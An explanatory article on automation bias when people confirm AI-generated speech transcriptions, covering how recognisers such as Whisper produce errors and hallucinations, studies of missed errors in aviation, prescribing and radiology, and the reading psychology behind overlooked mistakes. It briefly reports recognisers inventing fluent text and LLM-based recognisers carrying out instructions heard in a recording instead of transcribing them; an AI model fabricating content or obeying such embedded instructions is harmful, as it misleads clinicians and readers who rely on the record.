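# Automation bias in confirming AI-generated transcriptions: why users miss recognition errors and how confirmation design affects it

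## Speech recognition, its errors and the confirmation step

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded or live speech into text. People use it to dictate letters and medical notes, caption calls and lectures, transcribe meetings and give commands to voice assistants. The text is often very good but seldom perfect, so most products end with a confirmation step, in which a person reads or hears the result and accepts, corrects or rejects it. This step fails when the person accepts wrong text. One explanation for such failures is automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's output as a substitute for seeking and weighing information oneself. How hard the check is depends on what the errors look like, which depends on how recognisers produce text.

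### From sound to text

Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, is a convenient example because much of the research on transcription errors tests it. It is no longer the most accurate model, but according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) it is still the one used in production. Its developers describe how it works in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The software cuts the audio into 30-second stretches and converts each into a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy in each of 80 frequency bands, measured every 10 milliseconds. A neural network called the encoder turns this chart into a series of numbers that summarise the sound. A second network, the decoder, then writes the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based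 on the encoder's numbers and the text so far. The software adds a likely token and repeats the step until the decoder produces an end marker. It can also build several candidate sentences at once and choose the best at the end, which is called beam search.

Because each token depends on the text so far, the decoder learns which words tend to follow which. It is in part a language model, a model of likely word sequences. Some recognisers lack this. Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, explain that in one older design, connectionist temporal classification, the prediction at each moment ignores the letters already written, so developers often add a separate language model. The software then scores each candidate text *y* for a sound *X* as

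score(*y*) = log P_AM(*y* | *X*) + α log P_LM(*y*)

where the first term measures the fit to the sound, the second measures how likely the words are as language, and α sets the weight of the second.

This can make a system replace a rare word with a more common one, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a dentist says "unerupted". Based on the sound alone, that word has a probability of 0.6 and "uninterrupted" has 0.4. The language model, trained on far more ordinary prose than dental records, gives them probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01. With α at 0.5 and natural logarithms, "unerupted" scores about −4.0 and "uninterrupted" about −3.2, so the system picks "uninterrupted" although it fits the sound less well. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records*, found this substitution when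 they ran 200 dictated records through ten systems. They also found "politically" for "palatally" and "axillary" for "maxillary".

The language model usually helps, because it resolves unclear sounds into words that make sense, but this also makes its mistakes plausible. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) explains that the decoder can give a high probability to a fluent sentence even when the evidence for speech is weak or absent. A mild form of this appeared early in Whisper's development, when the models kept writing plausible but almost always wrong names for speakers because many of the training transcripts named the person talking. Other errors are easy for any reader to notice, such as "overjowt" for "overjet" and "pathomeric" for "cephalometric", which the dental systems also produced.

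Newer recognisers rely more on knowledge of language. Many connect an acoustic encoder to a large language model (LLM) already trained on huge amounts of text. The *Open ASR Leaderboard*, maintained by Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), is a public comparison of recognisers. On 27 March 2026, six of its ten most accurate systems for short English clips used an LLM as the decoder.

### Kinds of error and the word error rate

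A recognition error is any difference between what someone said and what the transcript says. Suppose a patient's daughter says "she takes one tablet at night and has no pain", and the transcript reads "she now takes one tablet at nine and has pain". It contains a substitution ("nine" for "night"), an insertion ("now") and a deletion ("no"). The word error rate (WER) adds the three kinds together and divides by the number of words spoken:

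WER = (substitutions + insertions + deletions) / words spoken = (1 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 30%

The transcript is good English but reverses the meaning. Another transcript, "she takes a tablet each night and has no pains", contains three substitutions and also has a WER of 30%, but it would harm nobody. WER counts every word equally, although in medicine a short word can change the meaning in ways that matter. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of 32 studies by Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026), cites radiology reports with "one" in place of "none". It also cites a test in which systems from Google and Amazon got sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong more than 90% of the time, mostly by dropping or distorting them.

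The best system on the leaderboard had an average word error rate (WER) of 5.42% on short English clips, and the best on long recordings had 7.32%. The evaluators removed punctuation and fillers such as "um" before calculating these figures. Specialist speech is harder for many products. In the dental test, median WER ranged from 3.7% to 33.9% across the ten systems. Depending on the system and the background noise, between 2% and 66% of transcripts had at least one error that changed the clinical meaning.

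A hallucination is fluent text that corresponds to nothing said. In one recording, a speaker retelling a fairy tale says "Cinderella danced with the prince and...", and Whisper's transcript continues "Thank you for watching!" WER counts such text as ordinary insertions or substitutions. *FFASR* (2026) reports that heavy noise can produce so much of it that WER exceeds 100%. Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, tested 20 models and warn that a low WER can conceal dangerous hallucinations. A single invented sentence barely changes the WER of a long, otherwise accurate transcript.

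### Hallucination in Whisper and in current systems

The Cinderella example comes from *Careless Whisper* (June 2024), the study that made the problem widely known. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe 13,140 short segments from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They ran the segments in April and May 2023, looked for text that changed between runs, and checked the candidates by hand. Whisper hallucinated in 187 segments (1.4%). The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others, and long pauses made hallucination more likely. About 38% of the hallucinated transcripts contained something harmful, such as invented violence, a made-up illness or a false family tie. The count is probably too low, because the method missed any hallucination that was the same in both runs.

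By December 2023, only 12 of the 187 segments still produced hallucinations in Whisper. None did in rival services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at that time. The comparison was weak because they had picked those segments after Whisper failed on them, and another recogniser may fail on different ones.

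Later work shows that other recognisers do hallucinate. In *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), people listened to clips from company earnings calls and marked every passage in seven recognisers' transcripts that corresponded to nothing in the audio. All seven recognisers, including three from Nvidia, hallucinated, on between 21% and 44% of the clips. The researchers chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed most, so these are not everyday rates. More than half of the hallucinations were stock phrases such as "okay" and "thank you", but an LLM grader classed more than a quarter of each recogniser's hallucinations as severe. Some hallucinations appeared in transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25%.

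On more ordinary material the figures spread widely:

- In *NIM4-ASR* (2026), a benchmark by the developers of a competing system, two LLM-based recognisers hallucinated on 0.014% of English samples, and the highest rates, on song lyrics and on speech that mixes languages, were about 1.8%.
- *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports low rates for two speech LLMs on recordings from the European Parliament and up to 20% on noisy telephone calls. The labels were mostly automatic.
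- In the dental test, 57 of the 200 transcripts from an older Whisper version contained hallucinations, against one from a commercial scribe and none from the other eight systems.

Reported hallucination rates seem to depend about as much on the recording and the definition of hallucination as on the recogniser. Fabricated text may be very rare (0.014% is about one sample in 7,000) for someone who dictates in a quiet room with a current product, but it may turn up in every conversation for someone who reads captions of a bad phone line.

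Some recognition errors are easy to see, such as a phrase repeated in a loop. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports that a small Whisper model inserted more than 50,000 words when 30% of the audio was masked, and that 86% of them were in such loops. Qwen3, an LLM-based recogniser, hardly looped at all. But LLM-based recognisers can fail in other ways. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists unrequested translation, large deletions and carrying out an instruction in the recording instead of transcribing it. Large deletions are hard to notice because nothing in the transcript marks the missing words.

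It is still unclear why some failures produce fluent sentences and others produce loops or gibberish. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) disabled the last encoder layer in two recognisers unrelated to Whisper. Nearly all the transcripts from one recogniser, and most from the other, then bore no relation to the speech. An LLM judge found no fluent fabrication in a sample of 354 texts produced under this and similar interventions. But one of the same recognisers, left intact and given a recording with noise gaps, transcribed a description of birds that "look like a dinosaur" as one of a woman with things that "look like a diamond sword". Losing the audio is apparently necessary but not sufficient for a fluent fabrication.

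### Transcripts and notes

A verbatim transcript aims to give the words as spoken, so a checker can in principle compare it with the recording word by word. An ambient AI scribe instead records a clinical visit and uses a language model to draft a structured note from the conversation, which the clinician reviews and signs. The note may contain recognition errors from the transcript, and the language model can add its own errors, including statements that nobody made. It can also omit things the doctor and patient discussed. Word error rate (WER) is not useful for assessing these notes, because they are supposed to differ from the words spoken. A checker has to judge whether each statement accurately reflects the visit and whether anything important is missing.

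A transcript that an LLM has tidied up falls between the two. O'Kane and colleagues tested one such system, in which a second model looked for likely misrecognitions and corrected them. The error rate for clinical terms fell from 7.7% to 3.5%, and the researchers found no hallucinations in the output. But tidying can also remove the odd-looking words that would have alerted a reader to a problem, so any remaining mistakes may be harder to notice.

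### Who confirms, and against what

Four situations recur in the research on confirmation, and they differ mainly in what the user can compare the text with.

People who dictate usually see the text within seconds or minutes, while they still remember what they meant to say and how they worded it. This memory lets them check the text against what they said, but it also makes it easy to read the word they intended where the text has a different one.

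A clinician signing an AI scribe's note wrote none of it and checks its paraphrase against their memory of the visit, perhaps after seeing several other patients. The recording may no longer exist. Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, reported that more than 30,000 clinicians had begun using a Whisper-based scribe from Nabla, which erased the audio after use and relied on clinicians to edit and approve the notes quickly.

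A voice assistant confirms what the user said as part of the conversation. It may ask "Did you say Boston?" and wait for an answer (explicit confirmation), or continue with "What time do you want to leave for Boston?" and rely on the user to object if the city is wrong (implicit confirmation). The user knows what they said and has only a few words to check, but has to catch any error immediately and by ear.

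The last situation involves people who rely on a device to speak for them or to caption speech. Someone with impaired speech whose device repeats their words in a clearer voice knows what they meant, but the listener may already have reacted to the wrong version. A deaf person who reads captions has no access to the sound. Christian Vogler, who is deaf and directs a technology programme at Gallaudet University, told Burke and Schellmann that fabrications are "hidden amongst all this other text". Such a reader can notice text that makes no sense, but has little means of detecting an error in a fluent sentence that fits the topic.

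### Measuring whether users catch errors

The detection rate is the share of errors that the user notices. An error the user overlooks is a miss, and correct text that the user marks as wrong is a false alarm. The table shows three hypothetical users who each check 100 sentences, 10 of which are wrong.

| User | Errors noticed | Misses | False alarms | Detection rate | Sentences judged correctly |
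|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 90% |
| Skims | 5 | 5 | 3 | 50% | 92% |
| Doubts a great deal | 9 | 1 | 15 | 90% | 84% |

The user who accepts everything judges 90 of the 100 sentences correctly, because 90 are right, and scores higher than the user who finds nine of the ten errors. If only two sentences were wrong, accepting everything would score 98%. The share of correct judgements alone is therefore a poor measure of whether people catch errors, and it overstates users' performance more as recognisers improve. Studies that report the detection rate also need to report false alarms, since a user could detect every error by rejecting every sentence.

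The amount of editing doesn't measure how many errors users catch either, although software can log it without anyone listening to the recording. Atiku and colleagues cite work in which editors changed about 45 words on average in an AI-generated draft. Suppose a 450-word note contains ten wrong words. A clinician who rewrites 45 words for style but corrects none of the ten has edited 10% of the note, with a detection rate of 0%. One who changes only nine words, all of them errors, has edited 2%, with a detection rate of 90%. If a note has no edits, the draft may have been correct or the clinician may not have read it. Measuring detection requires knowing how many errors the draft contained, which takes the recording or another reliable account of what people said. "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth," William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told Burke and Schellmann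 about the erased audio.

The number of errors that reach the record depends on both the recogniser and the user. It equals the number of errors the recogniser makes multiplied by the share that users miss. If a recogniser makes 100 errors and its users catch 80% of them, 20 remain. A more accurate recogniser that makes only 50 errors also leaves 20 if its users have come to trust it and catch only 60%.

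## What automation bias is and what causes it

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, where computers had taken over much of the work of navigating and watching for faults. In a 1996 chapter, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka defined it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*). A heuristic is a mental shortcut. This one usually works because the machine is usually right, but when the machine is wrong, the shortcut leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong machine output, either without checking it or despite evidence against it.

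### The flight experiments

In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students operated a simulated aircraft on a computer screen. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when they passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had a monitoring aid, which displayed a message when one of these events occurred and recommended a response. Skitka told them that the aid could fail but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and recommended the wrong response to six others.

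Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, although the correct information was on the screen, and only one student followed none. The aid still helped overall: students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, a journal paper on a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) write that people without an aid outperformed people with a very reliable but imperfect one. In the NASA figures, this is true of the events on which the aid failed, but not of the session as a whole.

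Other researchers were studying complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little to notice when it fails. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey connected complacency with automation bias in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They attributed complacency to divided attention. A person with several tasks looks less often at one that a machine normally handles well, and spends the time on tasks that seem to need it more. Similarly, someone who has already received a recommendation pays less attention to information that might contradict it. On this account, the person need not be lazy or careless, and the habit is sensible until the machine fails.

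### Omission and commission errors in transcripts

The flight aid monitored for events and advised the user, whereas a speech recogniser produces text, so the definitions of the two kinds of error need some adapting. Accepting a wrong word or an invented sentence is a commission error. For example, a clinician who signs a transcript that reads "at nine" instead of "at night" has acted on wrong machine output.

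Overlooking missing content resembles an omission error. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and an AI scribe leaves it out of the note, the clinician can find the gap only by recalling the visit independently. The resemblance is incomplete because a scribe is not presented as monitoring for missing content, the way an alarm monitors for faults. Omission errors in the original sense become possible when software highlights doubtful words, because a user who checks only those words will miss a wrong word left unhighlighted.

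A single recognition error can also fit both descriptions. If the transcription drops "no" from "has no pain", a user who confirms the text overlooks a missing word and accepts a false statement. Studies of transcripts can avoid this ambiguity by counting substitutions, insertions, deletions and left-out content separately.

### The prescribing experiment

Lyell and colleagues tested for both kinds of error in medicine. They asked 120 students in the last two years of medical school to prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated computer system. Each scenario gave a short history and a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was clearly unsafe for that patient. In three scenarios, the system correctly flagged the unsafe medicine. In three others, it missed the unsafe medicine and showed a false alert for a safe one. In the remaining three, the students knew the system had no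 alerts. They could always open a standard drug reference from the prescribing screens. The researchers told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check them.

| Alerts | Scenarios in which students missed the prescribing error | Scenarios in which students withheld a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
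| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Students missed 69.5 percentage points more errors with incorrect alerts than with correct ones. The condition without alerts shows how much of this gap came from the help of correct alerts and how much from the harm of incorrect ones. Without alerts, students missed about half the errors, 40.8 points more than with correct alerts. The other 28.7 points are the harm, errors that students would have caught without the system. Comparing only correct and incorrect alerts would have made the harm look more than twice as large.

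The cause of those 28.7 points is somewhat uncertain. In every scenario with incorrect support, the system both failed to flag the real error and flagged a false one. Some students may have relied on the absence of an alert. Others may have dealt with the false alert and assumed they had found the scenario's problem. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

The researchers also varied the difficulty of the scenarios. Simple scenarios had three medicines and six pieces of relevant information, while complex ones had eight medicines and 17 pieces. In a third type, the researchers interrupted a simple scenario with a dose calculation. With incorrect alerts, students missed 79.2% of errors in simple scenarios, 79.3% in interrupted ones and 75.0% in complex ones, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that difficulty doesn't matter, because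 the complex scenarios were apparently not much harder. Without alerts, students missed 48.3% of errors in complex scenarios and 45.8% in simple ones. Students who were interrupted could also see where they had stopped from the partly completed order on the screen.

The participants were students with little prescribing experience, and their mistakes could not harm anyone. Lyell and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as rates for working clinicians. Still, the experiment shows that wrong advice can make people worse at finding errors than having no advice.

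### Proposed causes

Researchers have proposed several causes, and Lyell and colleagues note that it is unclear which of them are real and under what circumstances.

One explanation is that people tend to avoid the effort of checking when an answer is already in front of them. Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Warning*, give this explanation for why doctors accept wrong computer output. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who looked up less of the available information made more commission errors, as this explanation predicts. The flight experiment fits it less well. Students with the aid rated the task as no easier than students without it did and reported putting in as much effort. They were also no better at following the target with the joystick, where any saved effort could have helped.

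Trust learned from past accuracy is another likely cause, since a user who has seen a machine get things right hundreds of times has good reason to check less. Lyell and colleagues cite Bailey and Scerbo (2007) as evidence that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, making people less able to detect its occasional failures. But users can rely too much on a machine without overestimating its accuracy. Skitka's students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, yet they still missed two in five of the events it failed to announce. Similarly, someone who complains that dictation software makes constant mistakes may still sign a letter without checking it for errors.

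Competing tasks are central to the divided-attention account. In a 2017 systematic review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found automation bias in some single tasks, though not in others. Most researchers had long believed that it occurred only when people did several things at once, as pilots do. Competing tasks are not a necessary cause, but they may make the bias worse. The interruptions in the prescribing experiment provide little evidence of this, because students finished the calculation before returning to the prescription. A clinician who reads a note while listening to the next patient does both at once.

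Lyell and Coiera proposed that some single tasks produced the bias and others didn't because the tasks differed in verification complexity, or how hard it is to establish whether the machine is right. They also suggested that this difficulty adds up across simultaneous tasks. Bailey and Scerbo's experiment supports the idea that verification complexity matters. Some participants monitored dials with the danger zones marked, while others monitored plain numbers and had to remember the critical value for each of four measurements. Those monitoring numbers detected fewer failures. The prescribing experiment found no such effect, but its complex scenarios were hardly more difficult than its simple ones.

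Checking a whole transcript against the recording takes much longer than reading it through. A ten-minute conversation might contain 1,500 words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute can read the transcript in six minutes, but comparing it with the recording takes at least ten, plus time to stop and replay unclear passages. If software links each word to its place in the audio, checking a single doubtful word may take only a few seconds, but checking every word still takes the full ten minutes.

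Diffused responsibility means people make less effort when they share a duty with others or with a machine. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone, and the crews made omission and commission errors just as often. This is surprising because, if crew members checked independently, two people who each miss 40% of errors would both miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). Perhaps each relied on the other, or both relied on the machine for the same reasons, but the comparison doesn't show which. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied responsibility more directly, with airline pilots in simulated flights, and found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful people.

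Some people check and still miss the error. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which participants looked up all the information they needed to recognise that the machine was wrong, then followed it anyway. Researchers call this looking without seeing, or inattentional blindness. Memory can fail in a similar way. When Mosier and colleagues asked pilots to explain their decisions, some remembered signals they would have expected but that had never appeared. A clinician who checks a note against memory could similarly mistake a plausible sentence for something that happened during the visit. Readers also miss wrong words for perceptual reasons, regardless of who or what produced the text.

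Making users check should help if they skip checking to save effort, but an extra click or another reading may achieve little if they check and still miss the error. In the crew study, instruction about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Trained people can question a recommendation they see, but they have nothing to question when an alert fails to appear.

### Doctors with wrong advice

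Experience protects people only a little from automation bias. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

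| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well with correct suggestions, so experience made a noticeable difference only when the system was wrong. As with the prescribing data, the drops overstate the harm because they compare wrong advice with right advice, and some radiologists would have misread the difficult images unaided. Sánchez adds that the system was simulated and had a far higher error rate than systems in clinical use.

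Sánchez also describes a smaller eye-tracking study that did include unaided reading. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. These misses are omission errors. Where the readers looked was probably part of the cause, because their eye movements changed only when the prompts were wrong. The test cases included unusually many AI errors, so the effect may differ in size in ordinary screening.

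Large language models give advice in fluent prose, which resembles an AI scribe's output more than a mark on an image does. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six fictional cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received unaltered recommendations, and the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

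The group with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Half the cases contained no planted error and some physicians never looked at the advice, so a wrong recommendation probably had a larger effect on physicians who read it than the average difference suggests. But the trial had no group without ChatGPT, so the 14 points again combine the loss of good advice with the effect of bad advice. Sánchez points out that the trial also had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

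Other work suggests that wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study in which 223 healthcare professionals were significantly less accurate with incorrect AI recommendations than without AI. In a newer randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A low-effort cue about where to look apparently helped, but the trial tested the two pieces of information together, so it cannot show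 which one mattered.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no sign that doctors had adopted a model's text. It compared the notes of physicians who had help from a chatbot called PreA with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is some evidence against wholesale copying in practice. But the comparison tested for systematic differences, and a doctor who occasionally accepted a wrong statement would not necessarily have produced any.

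### Why rarer errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 by asking volunteers to search cluttered images for tools, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and become more willing to conclude that nothing is there.

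If the effect extends to proofreading, a more accurate recogniser will make its users worse at catching the remaining errors. The finished text may still improve, depending on the size of each change. Suppose a recogniser gets 5% of words wrong and its users catch 60% of the errors. In 1,000 words there are 50 errors, and 20 remain after checking. A new version gets 1% of words wrong, and its users, who now seldom see a mistake, catch only 40%. There are ten errors, and six remain. The text improves because the recogniser makes one-fifth as many errors, while the share that users miss rises by only half, from 40% to 60%. If the recogniser's error rate had fallen only to 4%, the same decline in detection would have left 24 errors, four more than before.

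The number of serious errors can also rise while the total falls. Suppose the new recogniser has eliminated mainly trivial mistakes, so that five of the errors in each version alter the clinical meaning. Users who catch 60% leave two of these serious errors in the text, and users who catch 40% leave three. The final document is then more dangerous, despite having far fewer errors overall. All these detection rates are invented, and the example assumes that users are equally likely to catch serious and trivial errors.

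In most experiments on automation bias, errors are far more common than in everyday work. The advice was wrong in half the prescribing scenarios that had alerts, in 30% of the later mammograms and in half the cases given to one group in the ChatGPT trial. Participants who notice several mistakes may become suspicious, but users of a good recogniser have little reason to. Users could therefore miss a larger share of errors in everyday work than in these experiments, although professionals may also take more care with real patients.

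### Automation bias or poor proofreading

People can miss half the errors in a transcript without being biased towards the machine. Proofreaders also miss errors in text that people have written, and the low-prevalence effect occurs without a machine too. To demonstrate automation bias, researchers need a control group that checks the same text with the same errors, but doesn't believe a machine produced it and gets no machine advice about where the errors are. Suppose people who know a recogniser produced the text catch 50% of the errors, and people who think a human typist produced it catch 70%. The 20-point difference would be evidence of automation bias. If both groups catch 50%, the problem is ordinary proofreading. The errors have to be identical because typists and recognisers make different mistakes, and some are easier to notice.

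The flight and prescribing experiments used a different control, in which participants did the task without an aid. This works when the machine's advice is separate from the task. In transcription, participants without a recogniser's output would have no transcript to check and would have to type what they hear. Comparing them with people who check a transcript would show whether a ready-made draft leads people away from what they would otherwise have heard, but not whether they would have treated a human typist's draft differently.

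That difference may be small. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians eight chest X-rays with written diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice substantially reduced accuracy, and its supposed source made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but this did not stop them from following it. About 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave the wrong diagnosis in both cases where the advice was wrong.

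In this case, apparent automation bias may be a more general tendency to accept an answer from someone else. The question is not settled. In a later experiment with the same materials, reported in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians were more accurate when they believed the advice came from an AI. All the advice was correct, so the experiment does not show whether the AI label makes people more likely to accept errors.

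No published study of transcript checking appears to have compared the same text with and without a machine label. The closest work comes from researchers who pay people to transcribe speech for training recognisers, and who often show them a recogniser's output to save time. Levit, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Don’t Count on ASR to Transcribe for You*, explain that this biases the transcripts and makes it hard to tell whether a new recogniser is better than an old one. Their alternative, in which one group of people proposes transcripts and another picks the best, outperformed the usual method in a side-by-side comparison, and recognisers trained on the resulting text were more accurate. Levit and Chang, in *End-to-End Crowdsourcing Approach for Unbiased High-Quality Transcription of Speech*, describe a similar process in which the first group works without a machine draft.

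This is good evidence that a machine draft influences people whose whole job is to transcribe what they hear. But the two methods also differ in how many people they involve and how they reach a final text, so part of the advantage may come from having a second group choose between versions.

Research on medical documentation has mostly been about other questions. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, and only 11 were about administrative work and documentation. Nine of the 11 included interviews, observation or written feedback about whether staff found the tools useful and acceptable, and three measured time objectively. Four compared the output with an external correct answer, which can show how accurate the output is. A study would also need a control group to show why a clinician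 missed an error.

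## Why wrong words read as right

Even a user who doesn't trust the recogniser can miss its errors, partly because of how people read and listen and partly because of the kind of errors it makes. Most are correctly spelled words, and many sound like what the speaker said. Typing errors are easier to spot because hitting the wrong key usually produces a non-word such as "pateint", which looks odd and which a spellchecker underlines.

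### Words that sound right

The dental dictation test by O'Kane and colleagues produced many errors of this kind. The ten systems got "Essix", a brand of clear retainer, wrong 97.5% of the time, and one wrong version was "Essex". They also wrote "inclination" for "proclination" (a forward tilt of the front teeth) and "hyper mineralization" for "hypomineralization", which changes the meaning from too little mineral to too much. A spellchecker accepts all of these, and the last two also fit the subject.

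Many people sound out words in their heads as they read, which psychologists call phonological coding. If readers get a word's meaning from its sound, a homophone (a word that sounds the same but is spelled differently) leads them to the intended meaning, and they miss the error. Researchers dispute how often this happens. They have studied phonological coding for more than a century, but Leinenger (2014), in *Phonological coding during reading*, notes that theories still differ about when it occurs and what purpose it serves.

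Context seems to strongly affect whether readers mistake a word for another that sounds the same. In experiments by Van Orden, Holden and colleagues (1999), reported in *What Swimming Says About Reading*, people did not mistake "break" for "brake" when they saw the word alone or had to decide whether it named an object. They made errors with such familiar words when the surrounding words strongly suggested the other meaning. A transcript usually provides such context, because the rest of the sentence is about what the speaker meant.

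*The Role of Phonology in the Activation of Word Meanings During Reading* reports six experiments on whether people noticed when a homophone replaced the right word in a meaningful text. Sound mattered mainly for rare words and for less skilled readers. A skilled reader may therefore notice "there" for "their" and still accept a wrong technical term. Medical terms are rare in ordinary English, but a specialist who reads them every day may recognise them by sight.

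Homophones differ only in spelling, so users who check a transcription by ear can't hear when one has replaced another. Hong (2017), in *Correcting Errors in Speech Input During Non-visual Use*, gives the example of "lost my sight" and "lost my site", which a synthetic voice reads out identically.

### Reading the word that should be there

Eye-tracking studies show that skilled readers look directly at most words, as Huang and Staub (2021) explain in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions*. Readers skip some words, but usually after recognising them at the edge of their vision, and they are unlikely to skip a word that differs from the one they expected. This evidence has mostly refuted the educationalist Kenneth Goodman's 1960s argument that skilled readers sample a few cues from the page and guess the rest, which would have explained why they overlook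 errors.

Readers still overlook errors. Staub's laboratory showed adults 36 test sentences mixed with 72 ordinary ones, and after each test sentence asked whether anything was wrong with it. Some test sentences were correct, such as "Amanda jumped off the swing and landed on her feet", and others had one of three types of error. The researchers later gave the same sentences to 17 children aged seven and eight.

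| Error | Example | Noticed by adults | Noticed by children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated noun | "jumped off the swing swing" | about 90% | 70% |
| Missing "the" | "jumped off swing" | 67% | 31% |
| Repeated "the" | "jumped off the the swing" | 46% | 18% |

Adults almost never objected to a correct sentence. Children objected to 17% of correct sentences and 18% of those with a repeated "the", which means that they could not detect the repetition. In a similar experiment, adults noticed about 86% of swaps between neighbouring words. All these people knew that they might be asked about errors, so someone reading a letter for its content would probably notice fewer.

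Skipping explains only part of this. Even when adults looked directly at both copies of "the", they noticed only 66% of the repetitions. Wandering attention explains some misses too. In one study, readers who missed glaring errors had responded less than usual to the words just before them, a sign that their minds had wandered. But Huang and Staub found no such sign for subtler errors. When readers missed a repeated "the", their eyes moved exactly as they did over a correct sentence, without pausing or going back.

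*Perceptual inference corrects function word errors in reading* (Staub, McMurray and Wickett, 2024) reports the same pattern for function words, the short grammatical words such as "the" and "of". *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected* (Staub, Wolf and Dillon) extends it to verb forms, using sentences such as "the cause of the headaches are unclear", in which a plural noun separates a singular subject from a wrongly plural verb. A reader who misses such an error apparently feels no doubt that could prompt a check. Software that timed the reading or tracked eye movements could not distinguish this reader from one whose text was correct.

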